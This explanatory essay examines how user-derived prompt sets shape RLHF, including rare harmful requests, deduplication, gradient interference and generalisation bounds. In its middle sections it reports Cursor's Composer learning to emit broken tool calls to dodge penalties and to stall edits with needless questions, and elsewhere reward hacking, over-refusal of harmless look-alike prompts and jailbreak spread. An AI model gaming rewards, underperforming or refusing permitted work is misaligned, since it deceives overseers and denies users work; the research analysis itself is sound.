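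A developer might use moderation filters, which detect harmful content, to delete hostile requests, set them aside for safety training, or limit how many enter the general prompt set. These uses would affect refusal generalization quite differently. Anthropic says it filters data by "deduplication and classification", and classification could cover any of these uses.

Deduplication, which removed many repeated templates from InstructGPT's data, probably affects some attacks in the same way. When a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards spreads online, thousands of people paste it in with small changes. Deduplication would leave only one or a few copies, so the attack would make up a much smaller share of the prompt set than of the traffic. That is sensible if the model learns enough from one copy, which depends on how well it generalizes.

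In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta model on WildChat and found that filtering for quality was essential because much of the feedback was noisy. They describe their selection in unusual detail. They dropped requests related to Midjourney, an image generator, and kept only users with enough past conversations and meaningful feedback.

They also used a language model to sort every user message by how it related to the previous answer:

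| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| New request later in a conversation | 40.40% |
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

Users rarely say an answer was good. More often they ask again and explain what was missing, and after the fifth turn such messages make up 83% of what users write. Jin and colleagues turned these complaints into training data by having a model revise the original answer to address the complaint. They paired the two answers, with the revision as the preferred one, and discarded pairs where the revision scored lower than the original.

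This method can't use a conversation in which someone asks one question, gets a good answer and leaves. Jin and colleagues therefore tried a second method that doesn't require the user to complain. It samples 64 answers to a request, and a reward model chooses among them using a summary of what that user has liked before. It still depends on users who come back often enough to have a history.

Despite all this selection, the requests remained varied. Jin and colleagues took 500 from their finished dataset and used numerical representations of the texts to measure how far apart they were in meaning. The average distance was 0.865, compared with 0.751 for HH-RLHF and 0.848 for HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers. Real conversations can evidently supply more varied prompts than the usual public datasets. However, an average over 500 requests does little to show whether rare ones are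 present, because a kind that appears once in ten thousand requests would most likely not be in the sample.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a training method from the Chinese technology company Tencent, selects training examples using a stricter kind of feedback, the user's own correction. The paper applies it to code completion, where a model suggests the code that belongs at the cursor. The system records the text before and after the gap, waits until the programmer has finished working there, and takes the code left in the gap as the right answer. Another model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion, and a verifier checks the result. The model then learns to produce the code directly. Programmers accepted 25.7% of the old model's suggestions and 35.7% of the new one's. The improvement carried over to users outside the company whose programmers supplied the data.

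Corrections work well here because the programmer wants working code and has to use the result. When a request is harmful, the user's feedback favours the wrong response. Anthropic reports that an Oxford laboratory in its pilot found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Suppose a model declines to write the fraudulent message to the grandmother and the user replies, "Just write it." Under Jin and colleagues' first method, a second model would revise the refusal to suit the user. Unless that model also refused or a filter caught the pair, training would favour the message over the refusal. Jin and colleagues say that jailbreak attempts, meaning prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, "require careful handling".

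A developer who trains a model on users' reactions therefore has a good reason to remove hostile requests, but will then need another source of prompts to teach the model to refuse them.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders infer most of what they believe about current prompt sets from terms of service, usage figures and a few technical reports. The companies say that user data is among their sources, but they seldom say how much of it they use or at which stage of training.

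Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades developers on such disclosures, giving one point or none for each item. In CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, Anthropic earned points for naming its methods of acquiring data and for telling users how their data might be used. It earned no point for the item on which products the usage data came from. It also declined to disclose the data's size or mix of languages, calling these proprietary. It mentioned deduplication and classification, but the graders found the description too broad to earn a point.

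Coding companies have been more forthcoming. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built by Cursor, whose code editor lets programmers hand tasks to AI. Cursor's researchers say they created "a problem distribution that reflects the most common use cases" for reinforcement learning, which is direct evidence that a current developer weights its training towards what customers ask for most. Later in training they gave more weight to harder tasks, judging difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning the model needed. This rule does not necessarily favour rare tasks, because a long but routine repair would get extra weight and an unusual request that the model finished quickly would not.

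The researchers had good reason to keep training close to what customers ask, because a model trained on tidy public problems would get little practice at interpreting short, vague requests. In CursorBench, an internal test drawn from their own engineers' sessions, the median task changes 181 lines of code and the median instruction is 390 characters long. In two well-known public benchmarks, the medians are 7 to 10 lines and 1,185 to 3,055 characters.

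For general chat models, it is plausible but unconfirmed that prompts from consumer chats make up a large part of the reinforcement learning set, that common requests dominate it, and that filters have removed most of the hostile prompts. A company could instead use its logs only to learn what people want, then have other people or models write the prompts.

### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor also trains on live traffic. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer, from users' reactions. Cursor first tried the approach on Tab, its autocomplete feature.

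Developers normally train coding models in simulated environments. Software can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but the user is much harder to simulate. Training on sessions with real users and tasks removes that problem.

Each cycle begins with the current version of Composer serving customers. Cursor's software records how they respond and turns billions of tokens of interaction into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust the model. Cursor then checks the new version for serious declines using a set of tests that includes CursorBench, and releases it to customers if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

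Speed helps the training as well as the product, because nearly all the data in a cycle then comes from the version being trained, so the rewards apply to what that version actually does. Jackson and colleagues say older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 by A/B testing, giving different users different versions at the same time. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and reported without sample sizes or margins of error, but they were measured on real customers, unlike most of the evidence on customer prompts.

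Two things went wrong, and both bear on how developers clean their data.

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command, and some calls fail because they are malformed. Cursor at first discarded these examples, a routine cleaning step. Composer then learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail a task, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

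A broken call can score better than a genuine attempt. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, while a broken call gets 0. The broken call also scores better on any other task where failure is more likely than success. Training never rewarded broken calls directly, because they were removed from the data. It probably kept making genuine failures less likely, which shifted probability to broken calls, the only failures that were not penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples.

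Cursor's filter became an incentive because it depended on the model's own actions. InstructGPT's filters applied only to prompts, so the model could not trigger them. A chat developer could make the same mistake as Cursor with a moderation filter that discarded every conversation in which the model's answer contained something harmful. Those answers would never receive a low score, so training could not directly discourage them.

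In the second, subtler failure, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and code it did not write could not lower that reward. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a moderate number of questions was good, but the reward never made asking another question a worse choice than making a risky edit. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

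As with over-refusal, the model does less than the user wanted because its training penalises bad attempts but not unnecessary hesitation. A developer who trained a chat model on complaints about harmful answers, without counting complaints about needless refusals, could expect it to refuse too often.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because a customer who needs working code will object, whereas a simulated test just records a higher score. They add that the reward must accurately capture what users want, and their argument depends mostly on this condition. Composer's users presumably disliked broken tool calls, but their annoyance had no effect on training while the data pipeline discarded those examples.

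Cursor is also considering versions for particular organisations or types of work. Such a version would fit its users' requests more closely, but it would get even less training on requests those users never make, unless Cursor added some to the training data.

### Old logs and missing requests

A log records what people asked an earlier model, and requests can change by the time the next model is released. Some changes are seasonal. According to Anthropic, conversations about tax were eight times as common on Claude on 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax return deadline, as on an average day in May. A prompt set collected in May would have given tax an eighth of the weight it had on that day in April.

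Usage also changes with the technology. OpenAI reports that after it released a new image model in April 2026, messages about making, analysing or finding images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total and became ChatGPT's fastest-growing use. The work people give to agents has also grown. Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and that a blog post that takes 13 rounds of conversation in the chat app typically takes one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool. Cursor found that tasks in the third version of CursorBench involved more than twice as many files and lines as those in the first, and that programmers had begun to delegate new jobs, such as monitoring experiments. A prompt set made from old chats would contain few such requests.

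Individual users also change over time. OpenAI reports that six months after joining ChatGPT, people had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task as in their first four weeks. A log with many new users would contain a larger share of the simpler tasks that people try first.

These figures show that traffic changes, sometimes within weeks. They don't measure how much training on older prompts harms a model. To measure that, a developer would have to train one model on last year's prompts and another on this year's, with everything else equal, and test both on current requests. Cursor's A/B results come close but don't isolate the benefit of fresh data, because the updated model had also received more training.

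A five-hour cycle shortens the delay only when users react quickly, and Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

Second, people may stop asking for what a model refuses or does badly. For example, GPT-3's traffic contained few plain instructions, so OpenAI had to pay writers to supply more. People also ask for more of what works, which is why requests for images grew after the new model came out.

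The consequences could build up over several rounds of training. If 2% of requests are harmless questions about medicines that a model wrongly refuses, and half the people asking them give up each month, such questions will make up about 0.25% of the traffic after three months. The next prompt set drawn from the log would then have an eighth as many of the examples needed to correct the fault, and the drop in complaints could be mistaken for an improvement.

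How often this happens is unknown. The Oxford study linked refusals to pushback within a conversation, and Jin and colleagues counted how often people tried again, so both describe users who stayed. Jin and colleagues predict that users will change their behaviour as models improve. The companies could test for the effect with logs they already hold. When a model's refusal rules change, they could compare people who were refused with similar people who were not, and count how many in each group ask for that kind of help again in the following months.

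## How much training a rare request receives

How often a request appears in training affects how well a model learns it, because real training never reaches the policy that maximises the reinforcement learning objective. That policy does not depend on how often each prompt appears, so in theory a request that makes up one in ten thousand training prompts should be learned as well as any other.

### The ideal policy

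The objective adds up one term per prompt and multiplies each by D(x), the prompt's share of the training distribution. If a policy could choose its answers to each prompt separately, it could maximise each term by itself. For a single prompt x, the term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Now define a new policy from the starting model and the reward:

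$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and putting that back into the term turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy for this prompt. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) states this result as a lemma. Multiplying the whole term by D(x), a positive number, does not change which policy is best, so the best policy for a prompt is the same whether the prompt makes up half the prompt set or a millionth of it.

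Suppose the starting model has a 1% chance of refusing to write the message that would trick the grandmother out of her password. If the reward model scores a refusal one point above a finished message and β is 0.1, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the ideal policy refuses 99.6% of the time. If the refusal scores only half a point higher, the ideal policy refuses 60% of the time. These figures depend on the reward, β and the starting model, but not on the number of fraudulent requests in the prompt set.

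If D(x) is zero, the term for prompt x disappears, so the objective has the same value whether the model answers that prompt with a refusal or a scam message. The model's behaviour on that prompt then depends on its earlier training and on the side effects of training on other prompts.

### Why frequency matters after all

Imagine a model with one adjustable number z for each prompt, which sets the log-odds of refusing it (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying). Each training step moves z in proportion to

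$$D(x)\;p(1-p)\,\big[\Delta r - \beta\,(z - z_0)\big]$$

Here p is the current chance of a refusal, Δr is the refusal's lead in reward, and z₀ is the starting value of z. z stops moving when the bracket reaches zero, which is exactly the ideal policy. D(x) affects how fast z gets there, but not where it stops. If a request is a hundred times rarer, z takes about a hundred times as many steps to move as far. The factor p(1 − p) slows z further when refusals start out rare. It is 0.25 if the model refuses half the time but 0.0099 if it refuses 1% of the time.

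Real training stops early, and Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error that remains after T steps. The part of the bound due to unfinished training shrinks like T to the power −1/4 if every step uses the whole prompt set, and like T to the power −1/8 if every step uses one prompt. To make this part as small as the error from having only n prompts, the developer would need n² steps in the first case and n⁴ in the second. For the 31,144 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning set, that means about 970 million steps and nearly a quintillion steps, respectively. These are worst-case figures, and models learn useful things much sooner, but training could easily end before a model has learned to handle a rare request as well as common ones.

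Real models also share their parameters among all prompts. If a model cannot tell two requests apart, it has to treat them alike, and training favours the response that suits the more frequent one. If refusing gains a point on each harmful request but loses a point on each harmless one, and there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, the average effect of refusing is −0.98 points, so the best shared policy is to comply. A model that can tell the requests apart can, in principle, learn a different response to each.

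Errors in the reward model also matter, because the ideal policy depends exponentially on the reward. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.3 points changes the odds of refusing by a factor of about 20. Such errors are most likely on unfamiliar kinds of request, where more reinforcement learning would only strengthen the wrong preference in the policy.

### The chance that a request is missing

A developer who draws n prompts independently misses a request with share q altogether with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. These are the figures for 31,144 draws, the size of InstructGPT's set:

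| Share of requests | Expected number in the set | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 31 | Under one in a trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

If a request makes up 1 in 100,000 customer prompts, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Rare requests can be common as a group. If a hundred kinds of fraud each account for 1 in 100,000 requests, together they make up 0.1% of requests. A set of 31,144 prompts would then contain about 31 examples of fraud, but no examples of about 73 of the hundred kinds. Whether that is a problem depends on how well training the model to refuse one kind of fraud teaches it to refuse another.

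People tend to send the same kind of request repeatedly, so real prompts are not independent draws. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning set came from roughly 5,200 customers, at about six prompts each. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 asks only for a certain kind of help, and nobody else asks for it. The expected number of such prompts is still about three, but the chance of having none rises from 4% under independent draws to about 60%, because the set includes such prompts only if it includes one of those customers.

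A cap on prompts per customer mainly affects requests of a kind that comes almost entirely from one customer, and has little effect on requests that many people make occasionally. With a cap of 200 prompts, one customer could supply at most about 0.6% of a set this size.

Deduplication can raise or lower a rare request's share of the prompts. If half of all traffic consists of repeated templates and deduplication removes nearly all of them, a request that nobody repeats doubles its share. For a request that starts at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a later random draw misses it falls from 4% to 0.2%. But a widely copied attack loses share. If only one copy in a hundred survives, the attack's share falls from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in a million, and the draw would miss it 97% of the time. A developer can avoid this by drawing the prompts first and removing duplicates afterwards, because at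 least one copy of each prompt drawn then survives.

### How training on one prompt changes another

A request that is missing from the prompt set can still be affected by training, because each step changes parameters that the model uses for every request. The gradient of an answer's probability is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), the similarity between two prompts is the inner product of their gradients:

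$$\kappa(x,x') = \big\langle \nabla p(x),\, \nabla p(x') \big\rangle$$

where p(x) is the chance that the model answers prompt x correctly. A small step of size η that improves the answers to x changes the chance of a correct answer to x′ by about η κ(x, x′). If κ is positive, practice on one prompt helps with the other. If it is negative, practice on one makes the other worse, which Barakat and colleagues call negative interference. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives a similar rule for the objective with the penalty. The change in the model's answer to any prompt is a sum over the training prompts, each weighted by its reward and its similarity.

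Frequency now matters a great deal, because common prompts appear in that sum far more often than rare ones. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose each harmful training prompt pushes the model towards refusing the request about the grandmother, with similarity 1. Each common prompt, such as the one asking for a summary of the supplier's email, pushes it slightly towards complying, with similarity 0.05. If harmful prompts have a share s of the training set, the net push towards refusal is

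$$s - 0.05\,(1-s)$$

When harmful prompts have a share of 0.1%, the net effect on refusal is 0.001 − 0.050, or −0.049. The common prompts have about fifty times the effect of the harmful ones, so the model becomes more willing to help with the fraud even though training rewarded a refusal on every harmful prompt. The two effects balance when s is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

The outcome depends heavily on the one number that nobody knows in advance:

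| Push from each common prompt | Net push at a 0.1% share | Share of harmful prompts needed for balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 towards compliance | 0.049 towards compliance | 4.8% |
| 0.001 towards compliance | Almost none | 0.1% |
| None | 0.001 towards refusal | Any share is enough |
| 0.05 towards refusal | 0.051 towards refusal | None needed |

In the last row, ordinary prompts provide nearly all the training that teaches the model to refuse the fraud, and it would learn to refuse even with no harmful prompts in the set. This could happen if training on customers' prompts often rewards the model for keeping to a rule or admitting that it can't do something. So the fact that a request is rare does not by itself show that the model will handle it badly.

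The example also assumes that every prompt changes the model by the same amount throughout training. In practice, a common prompt changes the model less once the model answers it well, so the harmful prompts may account for a larger share of the change later on.

### Measured similarities

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) measured some of these similarities in real models by comparing gradients from different templates, meaning different ways of wording a prompt. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0.54 in two Llama models. The templates pushed 57% of the trainable parameters in opposite directions in the smaller model and 64% in the larger. Rewording alone can therefore remove much of the shared effect. If harmful prompts in the example had a similarity of 0.54 to the new request instead of 1, they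 would need a share of about 8.5% to balance the common prompts.

Training on a small number of refusals can nevertheless make a model refuse many other prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The harmful prompts made up 4.8% of the total, a figure unrelated to the invented balance point. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest refused at least 75%. All three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

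Lu and colleagues trace both effects to the same cause. They measured a version of gradient similarity on 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. Similarity between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes stayed high throughout training. To the model, "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" was close to a question about how to get rid of disliked people. When they first trained the model to separate its internal representations of the two groups, over-refusal fell while most of the safety benefit remained. This supports their explanation, because changing the similarity also changed the spread. However, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may behave differently.

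In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or code, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and compared the resulting parameter changes. After supervised fine-tuning, the changes for different tasks had similarities of 0.1 or more in size, and some pointed in opposite directions. After reinforcement learning, the average similarity was around 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning on one task lowered accuracy on the others by an average of 5.1 percentage points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 2.3 points.

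Part of the explanation is that the reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which cancels the reward for whatever the answers have in common. If all sixteen summaries of the supplier's email comply with the request, training favours the better summaries but does not reinforce compliance itself. In supervised fine-tuning, every demonstration of a finished summary also teaches the model to comply. The push towards compliance in the invented example is therefore a more plausible worry for supervised fine-tuning than for this kind of reinforcement learning.

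In reinforcement learning, training on one task can affect another even when the overall similarity between their gradients is near zero. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that the similarity between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero throughout training, but performance on mathematics still declined later on. The conflict appears to lie in particular parts of the network, and averaging over all the parameters hides it. Zhu and colleagues also found near-zero overall similarity, but in their work performance on untrained tasks improved. A single similarity score for the whole model is therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a given request.

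Tomihari gives a reason to expect training on one prompt to have some effect on replies to unrelated prompts. In two models of around three billion parameters, the internal features of different prompts and answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 and 0.66. One component of the training update depends only on these features, so when they are all similar, it raises the probability of a rewarded token whatever the prompt. For example, rewarding answers that begin with "Sure" would also make replies to harmful requests a little more likely to begin with "Sure". A second component can distinguish between prompts, and Tomihari argues that effective learning depends on it.

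A developer also cannot judge similarity from a prompt's subject. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examined models that began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code. The gradients of the insecure examples aligned with those of the harmful answers. Using only this alignment, the method ranked a randomly chosen insecure example above a closely matched secure one up to 86.5% of the time. The analysis also points to plain, direct answers as harmless-looking examples that may weaken a model's safety, and customers' prompts call for such answers.

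All of these accounts describe small steps. The similarities can change as the parameters do, so a long training run can have results that no measurement at the start would have predicted. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that fine-tuning does not necessarily follow the simple rule, but that penalising departures from the pretrained model can make it do so. The penalty in preference training tends to have a similar effect, although it limits changes in the answers and not directly in the parameters.

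### When all the answers score alike

A rare prompt can appear in the training set and still teach the model nothing. GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage, which says how strongly to reinforce it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If every answer gets the same reward, every numerator is zero, and the standard convention is to set all the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) shows in a lemma that the reward then has no effect on the model. Only the penalty for leaving the starting model remains, and it pulls the model back towards its old answers. Researchers call prompts whose answers all get the same reward "zero-variance prompts", as in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026).

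This greatly reduces the training that rare harmful requests receive if the model usually complies with them. If the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and the model refuses 1% of the time, the chance that a group of sixteen answers contains at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The other 85% of the time, the model learns nothing from the prompt. For a request that makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, one pass through 31,144 prompts gives an average of only 0.46 groups from which the model could learn. The chance of getting no such group is 63%, compared with a 4% chance that the request is missing from the set.

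Finely graded reward model scores rarely tie exactly, but this can make the problem worse. Sixteen scam messages might all score close to −3, with tiny differences for grammar and tone. Dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as the gap between a good and a bad answer to another prompt, so the model would learn to write slightly better scam messages.

The same effect helps rare prompts once a model has mastered the common ones. If all sixteen summaries earn full marks, that prompt also stops adding to the training signal, and a larger share of the remaining signal comes from prompts where the model is still inconsistent.

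Many developers of reasoning models now discard prompts whose answers all score the same, as Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) note in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists variations that include replacing these groups of identically scored answers with new groups, predicting which prompts will produce them and skipping those prompts, and adjusting the advantages so that they don't vanish. Discarding and skipping save computing, but they remove the requests that the model always gets wrong along with those it always gets right. A harmful request that the model never refuses would drop out of training, just as an easy sum would. Barakat and colleagues prove that giving extra weight to prompts with low success can lower average success if those prompts interfere negatively with the rest.

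### Guarantees for a different mix of requests

Theorists have tried to say how well a trained policy must do when the requests it meets differ from those in training. Let D be the training distribution and D′ the new one. Liu and colleagues require that no prompt be too much more common in the new distribution than in the old:

$$C = \sup_x \frac{D'(x)}{D(x)} < \infty$$

On each prompt, the policy falls short of the best possible reward by zero or more. D′ gives each prompt at most C times the weight that D does, so the average shortfall under D′ is at most C times the average under D. Liu and colleagues combine this with their main theorem to get a bound that shrinks like C/√N, where N is the number of human comparisons used to learn the reward.

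If harmful requests make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5% of the requests a new product receives, the ratio is 50 and the bound is 50 times looser. The developer would need 50², or 2,500, times as many comparisons to make up for that with data alone. For an attacker who sends only harmful requests, the ratio is 1,000. If the training distribution contains no requests of that kind, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

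A simple example shows why the guarantee has to be so weak. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a model gets 0 on every harmful request and 1 on everything else, its average loss on the training distribution is at most 0.001, which a developer could easily overlook. The average loss can reach 0.05 on the new product's traffic and 1 on the attacker's requests.

The condition applies to each individual prompt, not to broad categories such as "harmful". A prompt set with many fraud requests in English but none in Swahili fails the condition for fraud requests in Swahili. Liu and colleagues checked the condition by converting the prompts from their training data and two public tests into lists of 1,536 numbers and plotting them in two dimensions. They judged that the training prompts approximately covered the tests. Such a plot can show that the test prompts are not entirely unlike the training prompts,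 but it would not show a gap along any of the other dimensions.

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) separate the error into three parts. The first comes from using a limited number of prompts and answers, and the second from applying the reward model to prompts and answers unlike those it learned from. The third arises because developers often cap extreme values when they estimate the penalty, which causes a mismatch that more data cannot remove.

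With n prompts and K answers to each, the first part is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}$$

with probability 1 − δ. K appears only in the second term, so no number of answers per prompt can make up for having too few prompts. If every answer costs the same to produce, the bound is tightest with one answer to each of as many prompts as possible. This favours variety, but Tang and colleagues are analysing how accurately a sample of prompts measures a policy. It is not advice for GRPO, which cannot compare anything with only one answer.

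With 31,144 prompts and sixteen answers to each, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.01 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This assumes the policy was chosen before the prompts were drawn, and the bound is looser for a policy trained on them. A model that failed on every request in a category with a 0.1% share would lose at most 0.001 in average reward, a tenth of the bound. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the model fails completely on a rare kind of request.

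For the second part, Tang and colleagues multiply the reward model's typical error by two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy's answers. The prompt factor is smaller than the ratio C because it averages over prompts instead of taking the worst case. When harmful requests go from 0.1% of the reward model's training prompts to 5% of actual use, the prompt factor is about 1.8, while C is 50. Separating the two factors could help a developer decide whether to collect new prompts or new judgements of the current model's answers.

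The policy factor is larger. If training works as the developer wants and raises refusals of the fraudulent request from 1% to 99%, this factor is at least 9.9. With the prompt factor included, a typical reward error of 0.1 then gives a bound of about 1.8, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. In this example, the theorem's guarantee gets weaker as training becomes more successful.

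### What the bounds leave open

Li and colleagues come closest to explaining why a model might do well on prompts it has never seen. Their condition concerns the features of a prompt and answer that determine the reward, not the exact text. English examples could cover a fraudulent request in Swahili if the model represents both in nearly the same way. But they assume that the features stay fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, and they tested their predictions in simulations with 24 and 32 features. They warn that applying such guarantees where safety is critical could lead people to underestimate errors, because real human preferences may not fit the assumed form.

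Nobody can calculate most of these quantities for a commercial model, because that would require knowing the true reward, the probability of every prompt in training and in use, and the features that matter. The bounds also describe the worst case their assumptions allow, so even where the ratio is infinite, a model may still refuse reliably because it learned to refuse similar prompts in training.

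## Experiments that change the prompts

Researchers can change only the training prompts and compare the resulting models, instead of relying on theoretical bounds. So far they have done this mostly to improve general quality and performance in mathematics and code.

### Real prompts and synthetic ones

The cleanest comparison is in NVIDIA's *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). Sun, Zhang and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained one copy on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of conversations with 25 models, and another on synthetic prompts.

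For each prompt, the starting model wrote several answers and a large reward model scored them. The researchers paired the best-scoring answer with a random one and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reinforcement learning and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The same reward model stood in for human judges in the final tests, so differences in the results can't come from a mismatch between the training and test judges.

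The win rates below are against the starting model, with 95% confidence intervals over three runs. AlpacaEval is a public set of 805 instructions.

| Training prompts | New LMSYS prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |
| Synthetic | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

Sun and colleagues discuss the result that training on real users' prompts from LMSYS worked better than training on synthetic prompts when tested on other LMSYS prompts. On AlpacaEval, synthetic prompts worked better. The intervals for the two AlpacaEval win rates overlap, but the average rewards (5.635 for synthetic prompts and 5.600 for LMSYS) differ by more than their margins of error, so the advantage of synthetic prompts there is probably real.

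Most of the improvement didn't depend on where the prompts came from. On the LMSYS test, the LMSYS prompts added 20.5 points to an even 50%, and the synthetic prompts added 17.3. This 3.2-point gap is far smaller than InstructGPT's lead over the models trained on FLAN and T0, perhaps because the synthetic prompts were closer to what users ask for than those public tasks.

Sun and colleagues also tried MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models. Its scores fluctuated so much during training that they showed hardly any difference between the two prompt sets. Differences of a point or so on a single benchmark are common in this literature and deserve some suspicion.

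### Five million more prompts

If the source of the prompts matters only a little, a developer might hope to make up for it with more prompts. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this at ByteDance in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They started with a million training prompts from public sources and human annotators, then added five million more, mainly from open-source collections. The new prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and creative writing.

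The researchers trained on all six million prompts with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. On their own broad test, a model with about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7, the same as after training on the original million. Performance peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

The researchers looked for the cause in the rewards. For many tasks, a reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. The reference was a known solution in reasoning tasks, and in other tasks it was the best of several answers from the starting model, as chosen by another reward model. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, which should have meant that they were better than the references. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found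 many were worse. The policy had learned patterns of wording that raised the score without improving the answer, a fault known as reward hacking. The hacking was more frequent and more severe in answers with higher scores.

Their remedy was a selection rule called Pre-PPO:

1. Take the reward scores that the new prompts received in the first run.
2. Normalise the scores within each domain, because some kinds of task score higher than others.
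3. Keep the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts.
4. Add these to the original million and train again.

A low score suggests that the model still has something to learn from the prompt and has not found a way to cheat on it. With this rule, a model of about 150 billion parameters improved from 34.0 to 35.1 on a harder version of the test. The researchers also trained on code and mathematics first, where rewards are harder to cheat. Together the two changes brought the score to 35.4 and raised human evaluators' ratings from 64.4 to 67.6. The gains are modest, but they appeared in both sizes of model. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave noticeably worse results than keeping 10%.

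### What the selection rule does to the mix

The rule also reduces the share of new prompts in the set. They made up five-sixths of it in the first run but only a third after selection, when about 500,000 remained beside the original million. A kind of request that appeared once in every 1,000 original prompts and never in the new ones would have fallen to 1 in 6,000 in the first run and recovered to 1 in 1,500 after selection. Some of the benefit may therefore come from diluting the original prompts less. Shen and colleagues did not test a random 10% of the new prompts, which would have separated the effect of less dilution from the effect of which prompts were selected.

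Normalising scores within each domain stops the rule from discarding a whole domain because its scores are high, but the rule still favours certain kinds of prompt within a domain. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how much editing it took to turn one answer into another. In creative writing and role-play, the rule tended to drop prompts whose answers differed a lot, while in mathematics and logic it tended to drop those whose answers differed only slightly.

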